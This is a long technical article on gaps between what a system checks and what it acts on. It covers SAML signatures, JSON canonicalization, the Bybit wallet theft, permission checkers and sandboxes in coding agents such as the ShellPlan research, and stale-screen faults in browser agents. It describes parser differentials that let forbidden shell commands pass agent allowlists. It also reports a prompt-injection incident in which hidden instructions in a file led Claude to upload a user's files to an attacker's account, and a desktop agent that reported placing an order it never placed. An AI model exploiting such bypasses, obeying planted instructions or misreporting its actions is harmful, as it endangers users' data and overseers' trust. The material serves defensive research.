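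A signature can be valid even if it covers nothing. The signer may use an expression to select the elements to sign, and if a function name in that expression is misspelled, it can select nothing without causing an error. Software cannot reject every empty selection, because some are legitimate. For example, an application might require a signature over every price in a document that contains no prices. Only the application can determine whether an empty selection is a mistake.

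GitHub also reduced the number of messages that its software could misread. The official SAML rules allow many structures that identity providers never use, including unlimited assertions and, in some places, arbitrary extra data. GitHub first wrote narrow rules that accepted responses from Entra and Okta, which accounted for nearly 85 per cent of its single sign-on traffic. It then added only the structures that appeared in its other traffic. The final rules allow exactly one assertion and accept signatures only in the expected places, so GitHub can reject an ambiguous response before any code searches it for a signature.

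GitHub ran ruby-saml and its own older code on the same live responses, recorded any differences and used only the older code's result. In September 2024, about 3 per cent of the mismatches occurred because some customers' settings held an empty string for the identity provider's name. GitHub's code skipped the name check in those cases, while ruby-saml tried to match the empty string. The comparison also showed that GitHub's code was more lenient than ruby-saml about responses with several assertions.

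GitHub lists multiple parsers among its defences. They help if each parser carries out a complete check and the program requires both to agree, because an attacker then has to defeat both checks. ruby-saml also used two parsers, but each supplied half of a single check, so an attacker needed only a disagreement between them.

When a signature conveys a person's consent, Bartel and colleagues advise also protecting, as exactly as is practical, the information that the person saw. The software could sign an image of the screen, but the image would be hard for other programs to process. Alternatively, the software could sign the data together with the style sheets and settings that determined its appearance. For the joinery firm's manager, it would sign the payment call along with the template that turned the call into a sentence on the approval screen.

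### The same problem in JSON

Agent tool calls usually use JSON, which is simpler than XML. Rundgren and colleagues expect their canonical form, RFC 8785, to avoid many of the difficulties that XML developers had, partly because JSON has no namespaces or default values. But two programs can still read one JSON message differently, as with the payment call that contained two amounts. These examples describe jobs for an office printer:

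| Message | Possible readings | Canonical form under RFC 8785 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `{"size":"A4","copies":1}` | One copy on A4, whatever the order of the keys | `{"copies":1,"size":"A4"}` |
| `{"copies":1,"copies":2}` | One copy or two | None, because repeated keys are invalid |
| `{"job":9007199254740993}` | Job 9007199254740993 or job 9007199254740992 | `{"job":9007199254740992}` |

The job number changes because RFC 8785's number format cannot represent every whole number above 9007199254740991, while some programs keep the exact value. Two different job numbers can therefore have the same canonical form and hash unless the sender writes them as strings.

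Some parsers, however, convert a string to a number or a date while reading it, so `"055"` becomes `"55"` when they write it out again. The canonical form then differs from the one the sender signed, and a genuine signature fails verification. Rundgren and colleagues require programs to keep the original string and convert it in a later step. The string's meaning depends on the application. One program may read "055" as fifty-five, while another that treats a leading zero as a sign of base 8 may read it as forty-five.

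To verify a signed message by the method in RFC 8785, a program parses it, removes the signature, writes the remaining data in canonical form and checks the signature against the result. The check therefore covers the parsed data, not the text that arrived. If the message repeats the key `copies` and the parser silently keeps only the last one, the canonicalization code receives an object with one `copies` and cannot detect the repetition. RFC 8785 therefore requires the program to check for such faults when it parses the message, before it verifies the signature. The program must also check that the values make sense, since `{"copies":-5}` has a valid canonical form.

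The XML rule about using only what was verified applies here too. Suppose the original text names job 9007199254740993, but a policy engine reads the number as 9007199254740992 and verifies that. If the engine forwards the original text to a print server that keeps exact values, the server prints job 9007199254740993, although the signature check passed. If the engine forwards the canonical form instead, the server receives the number that the engine checked.

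JSON Web Signature, a separate standard, avoids canonicalization by encoding the data as a fixed string and signing that string, so the receiver can verify exactly what arrived. However, people can no longer read the data directly. Rundgren and colleagues say the main advantage of their method is that signed data can stay as ordinary JSON, and they mention logging as one of the tasks it simplifies. Even with JSON Web Signature, two programs that decode the same verified string can handle a repeated key in it differently.

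Software for AI agents has had this kind of fault. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896* reports that a Go toolkit for the Model Context Protocol ignored case in field names, although the underlying specification requires exact names. A policy engine between the agent and the server that looked for the exact name might miss a field that the toolkit would accept. Version 1.3.1 of the toolkit introduced a stricter parser, but Docker Scout's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* records that the new parser also matched some names too loosely and used the last value when a name was repeated.

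RFC 8785 would not have prevented the original fault, because it treats `copies` and `Copies` as different names and keeps both. The policy engine and the server could compute the same hash for a message containing both names, but the policy engine could still read it as a request for one copy while the server printed two.

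## The Bybit theft: signers approved what a screen showed them

In the SAML attacks, software verified one piece of data and acted on another. Something similar can happen when a person reads one transaction on a screen and signs a different one. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about 1.5 billion dollars this way on 21 February 2025.

Exchanges usually keep most of their customers' money in "cold" wallets, which are deliberately hard to move money out of, and a smaller amount in "hot" wallets for everyday withdrawals. Bybit's staff were making a scheduled transfer of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from a cold wallet to a hot one. According to Bybit's first notice (2025), an attacker took control of the cold wallet and moved more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token to an unidentified address.

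In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor. Many other accounts name the Lazarus Group, which the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes as an umbrella term for several North Korean teams. The Bybit theft was the largest known cryptocurrency theft until October 2026, when hackers took around $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, as Matthews (2026) reported in *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*.

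The attackers had tampered with Safe{Wallet}, a web application that Bybit's signers used to manage the cold wallet. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) traced the attack to a Safe{Wallet} developer's compromised machine. Bybit hired two security firms, Verichains and Sygnia, and neither found any sign of a break-in to the exchange's own systems, according to Bybit (2025). Verichains, quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025), concluded that someone had apparently replaced a JavaScript file on Safe's site on 19 February. The new version would activate at Bybit's next transaction, which came two days later at 14:13 UTC. (Bybit's first notice gave the time as about 12:30.) Sygnia found that the malicious code disappeared two minutes after the theft, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

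The foundation also reported that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in the source code of Safe's website. The attackers had changed the copy that Safe's cloud storage delivered to browsers, so an audit of the published source would have missed the change. Checking the web address didn't help either. In posts quoted in Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, wrote that all the signers saw the correct destination on a page with Safe's genuine address.

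### What the signers signed

The cold wallet was a smart contract, a program that is stored on the blockchain and controls money. It used multi-signature approval, which BlockSec (2026) describes as an n-of-m model in which a transaction needs signatures from at least n of the m authorised signers. Bybit required three. One signer proposes a transaction and signs it, Safe's server passes the proposal to the others, and once there are enough signatures, anyone can submit the transaction to the blockchain. The contract then checks that the signatures match the transaction.

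A signer can keep the private key on a hardware signing device, which has its own screen and buttons. The computer sends the transaction to the device, which displays it and signs only after the signer confirms. The key never leaves the device, so malware on the computer cannot sign anything by itself. The device's screen is also supposed to let the signer see if the computer has sent something unexpected.

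*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025), written for the security company NCC Group, examines the altered JavaScript. When one of Bybit's signers was about to sign, the code replaced the transaction being sent for signing. Afterwards it restored the original details, so the page could keep showing a routine transfer. Other customers' transactions went through normally.

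| | Routine transfer on the page | Data sent for signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Bybit's hot wallet | A contract written by the attackers |
| Amount | The intended sum in ether | Zero |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a "delegatecall" |
| Effect | Moves ether | Replaces the wallet's code |

A delegatecall runs another contract's code as though it belonged to the wallet. A Safe wallet consists of two contracts. One holds the money and stores the address of the other, which contains the rules for spending it. The signed transaction used a delegatecall to run a function in the attackers' contract named "transfer", the usual name for a token payment. The function overwrote the stored address instead of moving any tokens. The wallet then ran rules written by the attackers, who emptied it.

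The signers could in principle have noticed this on their devices. Rivas and colleagues reproduced the genuine and altered requests in a common software wallet and on one model of signing device. Both used EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for showing a message as labelled fields. The standard labels the outer fields but cannot decode instructions nested inside them, which appear as a long hexadecimal string. The most important visible difference was the operation number, which was 1 (a delegatecall) instead of 0. Even that had a precedent, because Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall on 14 January to move some tokens. Devices without EIP-712 support would have shown less.

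Blind signing means approving data that one cannot read. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Bybit's signers did this because they trusted the web page. Zhou signed last and, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, said afterwards that he had not verified the transaction data on his device.

### Three signatures, one source of information

Requiring three signatures protects against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but much less against a false screen that all three signers believe. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) point out in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that a quorum can approve the same malicious request if every member trusts one compromised approval service.

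In an invented example, three signers each miss a bad transaction one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if an attacker controls the page they all use, each signer must notice the substitution some other way, such as by reading the device. If each does so with probability c, all three sign with probability (1 − c)³, or about 86 per cent when c is 5 per cent. This still understates the risk, because it assumes the signers notice independently. If their devices all show the same unreadable string, they will probably all miss the substitution.

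To check the request independently, a signer would need a separate source for the payment details, such as Bybit's own transfer schedule, and separate software for reading the request. A fourth signer using the same web page would add little protection.

### An accurate record of the theft

The blockchain correctly recorded what executed, including the delegatecall, the change to the wallet's code and the transfers that followed. Investigators could reconstruct the attack from this tamper-evident log, and the FBI published dozens of addresses linked to the stolen funds so that other companies could block them. But blockchain transactions are irreversible, so an accurate log could not correct the decision that released the funds.

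Rivas and colleagues infer from the malicious code that Safe's server stored the original, harmless transfer with a signature for the altered one. If so, a simple check that the signature matched the stored transaction could have exposed the problem before the other signers approved anything. Safe has since added this check. An attacker who controls the page can still get past it by sending the server the altered transaction with its matching signature while showing the signers something else.

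The signatures at Bybit already covered a hash of the exact transaction that executed, so tying an approval to a hash of the action, as some designs for AI agents do, would not have been enough to prevent the theft. Syed and colleagues compare the problem with a European payment rule called dynamic linking. The rule requires a customer's authentication code to be specific to the amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes. Such a code protects against later changes, but the customer still depends on the screen to know which payment the code covers.

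### Readable signing

One remedy is for the device to explain the transaction in plain language. Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people for *What I Sign Is Not What I See* and found that 64 per cent mainly trusted familiar wallet interfaces or brands, while 32 per cent relied on contract data they could verify. Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated signing requests. Forty per cent would have signed one that allowed unlimited spending, although the group rated it the riskiest on average.

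In a further experiment with 128 participants, those who saw plain-language explanations identified risky requests more accurately than those who used a standard wallet screen, and reported less mental effort. But the explanations came from software running alongside the wallet, so an attacker who could alter that software could also alter the explanations. This is a reason to generate them on the signing device.

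The device needs a description of what a contract's functions mean. ERC-7730, a standard that the signing-device maker Ledger began developing in 2023, supplies this in a separate file. With the file for a token contract, the device might show "Send 500 USDC" and the recipient instead of a hexadecimal string. The transaction doesn't change. The specification, published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, is meant to let application developers write each file once for use in most wallets.

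In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) announced the standard's formal launch on 12 May 2026, with the Ethereum Foundation as the neutral host of a public registry of descriptions. The contributors included Ledger, its competitor Trezor and the software wallet MetaMask. The announcement gives no figures for how many wallets or transactions the standard covers. That month WalletConnect, which provides software linking wallets to applications, described the registry as operational but still urged wallets to add support to their 2026 roadmaps. Ledger had begun to require readable signing for one class of application, those that earn returns on customers' holdings. According to Ledger's *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts*, a single call without a readable description blocks approval. Overall, coverage still depended on what individual developers chose to add.

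A description can also be wrong. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* states that a file's inclusion in the registry does not mean anyone has approved it. Auditors can publish signed statements that a description matches its contract, and each wallet chooses whose statements to trust. If wallets start blocking transactions without a description, inclusion in the registry could in effect determine which contracts people can use, a risk that the proposal *ERC-8283* aims to reduce.

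In the Bybit theft, a description of Safe's own contract could have let the signing device show a plain warning instead of "operation: 1". The attackers' contract would presumably have had no trusted description, so the device could not have explained the rest of the transaction. This would have protected the money only if the signers had refused to sign a transaction the device could not fully explain.

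The device's own software can fail too. Ledger (2026) disclosed in August that its Ethereum app stored the number of operations in a list in a field too small to hold it. The count for a list of 257 wrapped round to 1, so the device displayed one operation while its signature authorised all of them. In a private test, the transaction receipt included 256 operations that the device had never shown. Ledger considers the conditions for an attack unusual and has fixed the fault, but points out that several apparently independent devices would have failed in the same way. The receiving contract could verify their signatures but not what their owners had seen.

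A second Ledger (2026) bulletin, published the same day, describes a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. While a person was reviewing a transaction, some apps let the computer change the details to be signed without changing the screen. Ledger fixed the shared software so that it refuses new commands during a review, and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault. Trezor fixed a related fault, recorded in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65058* (2026), in which its devices asked for confirmation of only the first part of a contract call but signed all of it.

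### Hash comparison and simulation

A signer can also enter the intended transfer on a separate computer, calculate its hash and compare it with the hash on the signing device. At Bybit the two hashes would have differed. This check is unreliable if the signer copies the transaction details from the compromised page, because both machines may then hash the same false data. Someone also still has to work out what the transaction does, because a matching hash doesn't show that.

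Simulation shows what a transaction would do by running it on a copy of the blockchain and reporting what changes. An accurate simulation of the Bybit transaction would have shown no ether leaving the wallet and a change to the address of the wallet's code, which looks nothing like a routine transfer. The simulation must run outside the compromised page, or the attacker can falsify its report. Its result can also become out of date, since a contract may behave differently if its stored data change before the real transaction executes.

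### Limiting what the wallet can do

Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet could do more than it needed to. A contract that could only send ether and tokens would have had no delegatecall to exploit, and its messages would have been easier to display. But Bybit would have needed another way to make its January token transfer, which used delegatecall, and a contract that nobody can upgrade is harder to repair.

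They also suggest an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies. Safe's contract accepted correctly signed transactions from anyone, and the attackers submitted this one themselves, so a service that only watched for suspicious requests might have raised the alarm too late. To block the transaction, the service would have needed to control one of the required signatures or a check inside the contract.

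In response to the Binance theft, Syed and colleagues propose that the service check each transaction before signing it. According to the exchange's preliminary account of that theft, investigators had found no evidence of leaked private keys. In the proposed design, a separate system records the payment the customer confirmed. Every group able to sign includes a participant that decodes the exact transaction and compares it with that record. The participant withholds its signature if any effect of the transaction is unclear. The design also requires a different approval process for changes to a wallet's code than for withdrawals.

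The design also rejects any request that would push the total committed in a period above a set limit. This limit alone would not have stopped the Bybit transaction, which had an amount of zero but gave the attackers control of the wallet's later spending. The restriction on code changes applies to that transaction. Even for ordinary withdrawals, losses can accumulate if the limit resets every hour or staff keep refilling the wallet.

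In tests by Syed and colleagues, a prototype rejected 1,200 invalid requests, accepted 3,000 valid ones and kept to a 100-unit budget in 20 trials with 64 simultaneous attempts. When they compromised the source of customer instructions, malicious requests passed, but the budget still capped the amount. The tests used synthetic records with their fields already separated, and the prototype did not decode real blockchain transactions. At Bybit, that decoding step would have had to recognise the delegatecall.

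Researchers have shown that approval dialogs in coding agents can also misdescribe the action a person is approving.

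## Coding agents: the permission checker and the shell each read the command

A coding agent writes and tests software, largely by running shell commands on a developer's computer. Many of these commands never reach an approval dialog, because the harness first checks each one against a set of rules and shows the dialog only when the rules require it.

The model writes the command as text. A checker in the harness, acting as the policy engine, parses the text and applies the rules. If the rules allow the command, the harness usually passes the original text to a shell such as Bash, which parses it again. The shell separates the programs from their arguments, fills in variables, turns wildcards such as `*.txt` into lists of file names, and has the kernel start each program. The shell doesn't use the checker's parse, so if the two parse the command differently (a parser differential), a command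 that the rules forbid can get through.

In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) gave the same commands to the unmodified checkers of eight coding agents and to Bash in an isolated container, and recorded which programs Bash started and which files changed. All eight checkers allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy. Li reported the defects privately on 22 November 2026, under a 90-day disclosure period. Li also counted 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval. About two-thirds of them were in one open-source agent.

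### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist names commands that may run without a prompt, and a denylist names commands that may not run. In Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, deny rules override rules that require a prompt, and both override allow rules. A developer who approves `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, can save the rule `npm test *`, where the asterisk matches any further text.

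Some permission checkers split joined commands and check each part separately. Claude Code splits `git status && npm test` at the `&&`, so permission for one half does not cover the other. OpenAI's *Rules*, which documents the company's Codex agent, describes similar splitting for simple chains of commands made up of plain words. If a script contains variables, wildcards or other advanced features, Codex applies the rules to the whole script as one command, without trying to interpret it.

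A rule that matches a command's text can miss the same action written differently. In Claude Code, a rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match a push with an option between the two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary" around the program, and calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the denylists it tested were fragile, because different commands can achieve the same goal.

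### Parsing the command once

Li's proposed remedy, ShellPlan, removes the second parse. It compiles the command into a typed plan, a data structure with separate fields for each program, its arguments and any files the shell would have opened for it. Suppose an agent at the joinery firm wants to count the lines in a list of invoices:

```
cat invoices.csv | wc -l
```

Here `cat` outputs the file, and the vertical bar sends that output to `wc -l`, which counts the lines. A simplified plan would look like this:

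| Step | Program | Arguments | Output goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `cat` | `invoices.csv` | Step 2 |
| 2 | `wc` | `-l` | The agent |

ShellPlan checks this structure against the policy. If it passes, ShellPlan starts `cat` and `wc` itself through `execve`, the Linux system call that runs a program with a given list of arguments. No shell receives the original text. The single-copy remedy for system-call wrappers follows the same principle.

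ShellPlan supports only a small, strict subset of Bash. If a command uses a feature outside that subset, such as `~` for the home directory, ShellPlan escalates the command to a person, who decides whether it runs.

Some arguments are determined only when the command runs, such as `*.csv`, which depends on the files in the folder at that time. ShellPlan expands these values itself, then checks the arguments again before starting the program. It needs the second check because, as Anthropic points out, a wildcard can expand to something that a program treats as an option, such as `-delete`.

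Even with a typed format, components can use the same field differently. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a related gate that judges a structured action and never parses shell syntax. A separate component can produce that structure from a command, or the agent can supply it directly. The two routes treated one field as having different roles, so the gate gave opposite answers to the same request depending on how it arrived. Jing found the fault with small tables that each tested one mechanism; 313 older test cases did not reveal it.

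Jing's design also issues a one-use credential with each approval. The credential covers the full argument list and the identity of the files involved, so a repeated or altered request fails. ShellPlan needs this protection between approval and execution less because it keeps the plan and runs it directly.

### When the parse is correct and the effect is forbidden

Programs interpret their own arguments, so a command can do harm even if the checker and the shell read every word the same way. The program `find` searches for files and looks harmless on an allowlist, but with the option `-delete` it removes the files it finds. A checker that looked only at the program's name would allow both uses. In Claude Code, a general rule that allows `find` does not approve its options for deleting files or running other programs.

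An early prototype of ShellPlan parsed commands but had no rules for individual programs' arguments. Li tested it on 55 cases in which a permitted inspection program caused a forbidden effect through its own documented features, and the prototype allowed 32 of them.

The later design specifies the acceptable options for each of 20 common utilities, the values those options may take and how many file names may follow. ShellPlan escalates any other use, so an option that Li overlooked leads to an unnecessary escalation instead of an unchecked effect.

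Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, needs an additional check. Settings stored in a project can make Git start other programs, and these settings do not appear in the command. ShellPlan therefore reads them first and runs Git only if every setting is on an allowlist.

### The single-interpretation theorem

Li proved two theorems about a formal model of ShellPlan. The single-interpretation theorem covers both possible decisions:

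- If ShellPlan cannot compile the command, or the policy rejects the plan, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of the files named in its redirections (instructions to read input from a file or write output to one).
- If the policy accepts the plan, every program that ShellPlan starts directly comes from that plan and has passed the final checks. No part of the original text goes to a shell.

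In either case, ShellPlan may also run a small, fixed set of read-only checks of its own.

This theorem identifies which programs start, but it does not limit what they do afterwards. Li's theorem about effects does, under two assumptions. First, an attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files in the project folder, while the installed programs and the settings outside that folder are trustworthy. Second, each specified program behaves as its specification describes, which means it interprets its options in the same way, writes no files apart from a few known exceptions, and starts other programs only under trusted settings.

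If both assumptions hold and every program in the plan has a specification, the plan can write only to approved redirection targets, with these known exceptions: temporary files made while sorting and an index that Git refreshes. The guarantee does not cover helper programs that the trusted settings start.

Li tested part of the second assumption by checking 1,213 options against the installed programs. The specifications correctly recorded whether each option takes the next word as its value, whereas an earlier version had nine such errors. The result applies to the program versions Li tested, and a later update could change an option's behaviour.

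Many useful programs have no specification. The testing tool `pytest`, for example, runs code stored in the project, which the agent may have just edited. A plan can name `pytest` correctly without limiting what that code does. When Li used a policy that permitted `pytest`, ShellPlan allowed 398 commands from recorded agent sessions. Apart from the known exceptions, 44 of these commands had effects that the read-only reference policy prohibited, and all 44 ran `pytest`.

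### What the checks cost

Li first tested ShellPlan on fixed lists of commands under a read-only policy, which lets an agent inspect files but not change them. ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 attacks. In a separate test of ordinary use, it escalated 12 of 161 read-only commands (7.45 per cent) and allowed none of the 316 commands that were not read-only.

Li tested working agents by giving ten models 19 tasks each. Nine tasks were attacks, six were standard development work, and four included requests for shell features that ShellPlan does not support. Nobody was available to approve escalated commands, so an agent had to find another method or leave the task unfinished.

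| Outcome | Without a gate | With ShellPlan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks | 62 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Standard tasks completed | 53 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Unsupported-syntax tasks completed | 40 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| All benign tasks completed | 93 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

The overall fall from 93 to 74 completions probably overstates how much ShellPlan would hinder capable models in ordinary work, because 15 of the 19 lost completions were in tasks written to provoke an escalation. The six frontier models, the most capable in the test, completed all 36 of their standard tasks with ShellPlan. The four smaller models finished 18 of 40 benign tasks with ShellPlan, compared with 33 without a gate. Across all ten models, ShellPlan escalated at least one command in 54 benign runs, and the agents still completed 36 of them, usually by rewriting the command.

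ShellPlan's checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task. Li also tried using another language model to judge each command, which took about six seconds per task and let six of the 90 attacks succeed.

ShellPlan did less well on recorded sessions from real agents. It admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps in sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems drawn from real projects. In sessions from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, it admitted none of 108. Every OpenHands command began with `cd`, which changes the current directory, and ShellPlan did not support `cd`. Across both sets, `cd` and a program for numbering lines accounted for 198 of the 221 read-only steps that ShellPlan escalated.

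Li suggests adding support for `cd` by tracking the current directory in the compiler. The plan would then need to carry that directory from one command to the next. A mistake in tracking it could direct a command to the wrong file, as in Garfinkel's example of a directory that changed after the check.

Replacing Bash can also change a command's result. ShellPlan matched Bash exactly in all 343 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified. But in a separate collection of shell commands, it printed `test=` for one command where Bash printed `test=hello world`. ShellPlan still ran the plan it had approved, but a model that wrote the command for Bash would have received the wrong output.

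### Failed audits and a matching log

Earlier snapshots of ShellPlan failed Li's own audits. The first found 15 faults, eight of which affected security. The second found another 18, including six security faults. One was a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. After ShellPlan authorised a write, another program could redirect it by replacing a folder on the path with a symbolic link.

ShellPlan now checks the path again when it opens the file, going through the folders one at a time and refusing to follow links. Li tested this with 1,000 attempted writes while another program kept swapping a real folder for a link. No writes landed outside the project, but 741 attempts ended in errors that ShellPlan did not handle properly.

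None of the 21 active attacks in the new audit succeeded against the third snapshot, which Li used for all the reported results. But the audit found that, when a policy allowed writing in the project, ShellPlan failed to recognise an unusual arrangement of Git's internal folders and could permit changes to Git's settings. Proofs about a model do not rule out faults like this in the code, and Li conducted all the audits published so far.

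Li also connected ShellPlan to an unmodified copy of Codex and disabled Codex's built-in shell. During 23 runs, a separate tracing tool recorded every program that the operating system started for ShellPlan. Each program matched either an entry in the log of calls to ShellPlan or one of ShellPlan's own checks. Because the trace came from the operating system and not from ShellPlan, the match supports the accuracy of the log.

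### Limiting effects with a sandbox

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a running program can reach. The operating system enforces these limits on the program and any others it starts. Anthropic explains that permission rules apply to a command's text before it runs, whereas the sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". If a program tries to write to a protected folder, the write fails regardless of how the checker parsed the command.

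Some vendors adopted sandboxes partly because text rules were hard to get right. Cursor, which makes a code editor, explains in *Agent Sandboxing* that allowing even a seemingly harmless command such as `find` gave its agent more permissions than intended. Cursor built a sandbox instead of writing ever more detailed allowlists.

Sandboxes can also reduce the number of decisions a person has to make. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code users approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Adding a sandbox reduced prompts by 84 per cent, because commands could run inside it without individual approval.

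The default limits differ between products. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a Codex sandbox that normally lets commands write only to the project and temporary folders and blocks network access. Claude Code's sandbox is off unless the user enables it. When enabled, it restricts writing similarly but lets commands read most files on the computer, including those containing passwords or keys, unless the user blocks access to them. ShellPlan does not address that risk either, because Li excluded reading files outside the project from the threat model.

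Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands only. Its built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and local Model Context Protocol servers run with the user's full access. An organisation can put all three behind one boundary by running the whole of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine.

Permission rules can also move a command out of the sandbox. According to Codex's documentation, a command that matches an "allow" rule runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. In Claude Code, if a command fails inside the sandbox, a matching allow rule also approves a retry outside it, although users can disable these retries. These exceptions are useful for programs that do not work in a sandbox, but they make the limit on a command's effects depend again on matching its text. ShellPlan keeps approval separate from sandboxing, so approving a command never changes the sandbox.

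Anthropic tried a stricter arrangement for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for people who may not know how to judge shell commands. The entire agent originally ran in a virtual machine, so nothing outside could exempt a command from the limits. But startup failures made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the software that calls the model outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside.

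A sandbox does not check whether an action matches what someone approved. If an agent may write anywhere in a project, the sandbox will let it delete the wrong file there. Network limits can be too broad in the same way. Claude Cowork needed to reach Anthropic's servers, so its sandbox allowed connections to them. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account.

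The sandbox had correctly checked the server's address, but the key determined whose account received the files. Anthropic fixed this by adding a check inside the virtual machine. The check accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request with an attacker's key no longer reaches the server.

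## Browser and office agents: conditions that change between the check and the action

Unlike a shell command, which at least names the program it will start, a browser agent's action is often just a click at a point on the screen. Its effect depends on what is at that point when the click arrives. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes home page. After the page first loads, the agent captures it and chooses where to click to continue reading. While the model is still working, an advertisement loads over part of that area. The click lands on the advertisement and takes the browser to the advertiser's page.

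A person would probably notice the advertisement and move the mouse, but an agent acts on a screenshot that is several seconds old. Xu (2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* and found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the resulting action, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Jiang and colleagues define the fault as follows. Write a for the action, s_c for the state of the page when the agent checks it, and s_u for its state when the agent uses it, that is, when the action arrives. Bind(a, s) is the concrete element or value that the action refers to in state s. A time-of-check to time-of-use fault exists when both of these hold:

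- s_c ≠ s_u
- Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

On the Forbes page, the action a is a click at fixed coordinates. Bind(a, s_c) is the part of the page the agent meant to click, and Bind(a, s_u) is the advertisement. A log of the coordinates would match both the click the agent chose and the click the browser received, but it wouldn't show that the target had changed.

Prices are more complicated. Suppose an agent may buy a plane ticket for no more than $600. It reads a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks "Buy". If Bind covers only the button, which has not moved, this is not a fault under the definition. Including the price in Bind would make it a fault, but a rise from $500 to $550 would then be a fault too, even though the ticket would still be within budget. The buyer needs to know whether the condition "price ≤ $600" still holds, not whether the price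 has changed at all.

### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynWeb, to measure these faults. It has nine purpose-built pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on live websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets. Each case pairs an instruction with a rule for deciding whether the change made the agent err. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

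| Kind of change | Example | Cases | Agents that failed every case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | A subscription box covers the link to an article | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket price rises past the budget | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 10 of 10 |

The other three agents (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) passed all five layout cases. They select an element through the page's code instead of clicking at coordinates. If the element moves, the action still reaches it, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. Another agent, Midscene, also reads the page's code but clicks at coordinates, and it failed all five. As with an open file, the contents can still change, and none of the three agents that passed the layout cases detected that the price beside the correct button had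 changed.

The failures were not equally serious. In two of the live cases, the agent only had to report a share price or the price of Bitcoin, and it failed if its answer was a few seconds out of date. The server rejects an expired password, so no wrong action goes through, but the agent may get stuck retrying. The purchases and bids are the most serious because they commit money based on a condition that is no longer true.

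An agent can also miss its target when nothing has changed. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3 per cent of the failures it examined to screen information that was nonexistent, stale or unconnected to the live target. One desktop agent had a tool that always reported the screen size as 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size.

### Checking again just before the click

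Jiang and colleagues address the problem by checking the page again immediately before the agent acts. When the agent captures the page, a monitor starts recording changes through two standard browser features. One reports added or removed elements, altered text and certain altered attributes, such as whether a button is disabled. The other reports elements that change size. The monitor runs while the model plans, and the harness reads the record just before the action. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the harness cancels it and alerts the user.

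The researchers added the monitor to an OpenAI sample agent that had failed all 14 cases, then ran each case ten times. None of the runs produced a fault. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

The result is better evidence of safety than of usefulness because it counts faults, not completed tasks. An agent that stopped on every busy page would also score zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless changes can cause unnecessary pauses. A page monitor also cannot detect a change that has not reached the page. For example, if the airline raises the fare in its database while the browser still displays $500, the monitor records no change.

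Xu tested a similar check for desktop agents, which may work across several applications. It compares the area around the planned click, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their state when the agent took its screenshot. With Claude Opus 4.6, it stopped the action in all 180 trials in which something visible had changed, and it raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials. The check took less than a tenth of a second.

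When a change affected what a button did but not how it looked, the same check stopped only one action in 45 trials, and only because of unrelated movement on the screen. When Xu ran these trials without the check, the agent reported clicking "Place Order" even though the form had gone to a different destination. A log based on that report would have recorded an order the agent never placed.

Once a check has found a change, the harness has to decide what to do next. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, compared three responses using the model Qwen3.8-27B, with 100 trials of each:

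| Change on the screen | Keep the original action | Run the model again | Update only the outdated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
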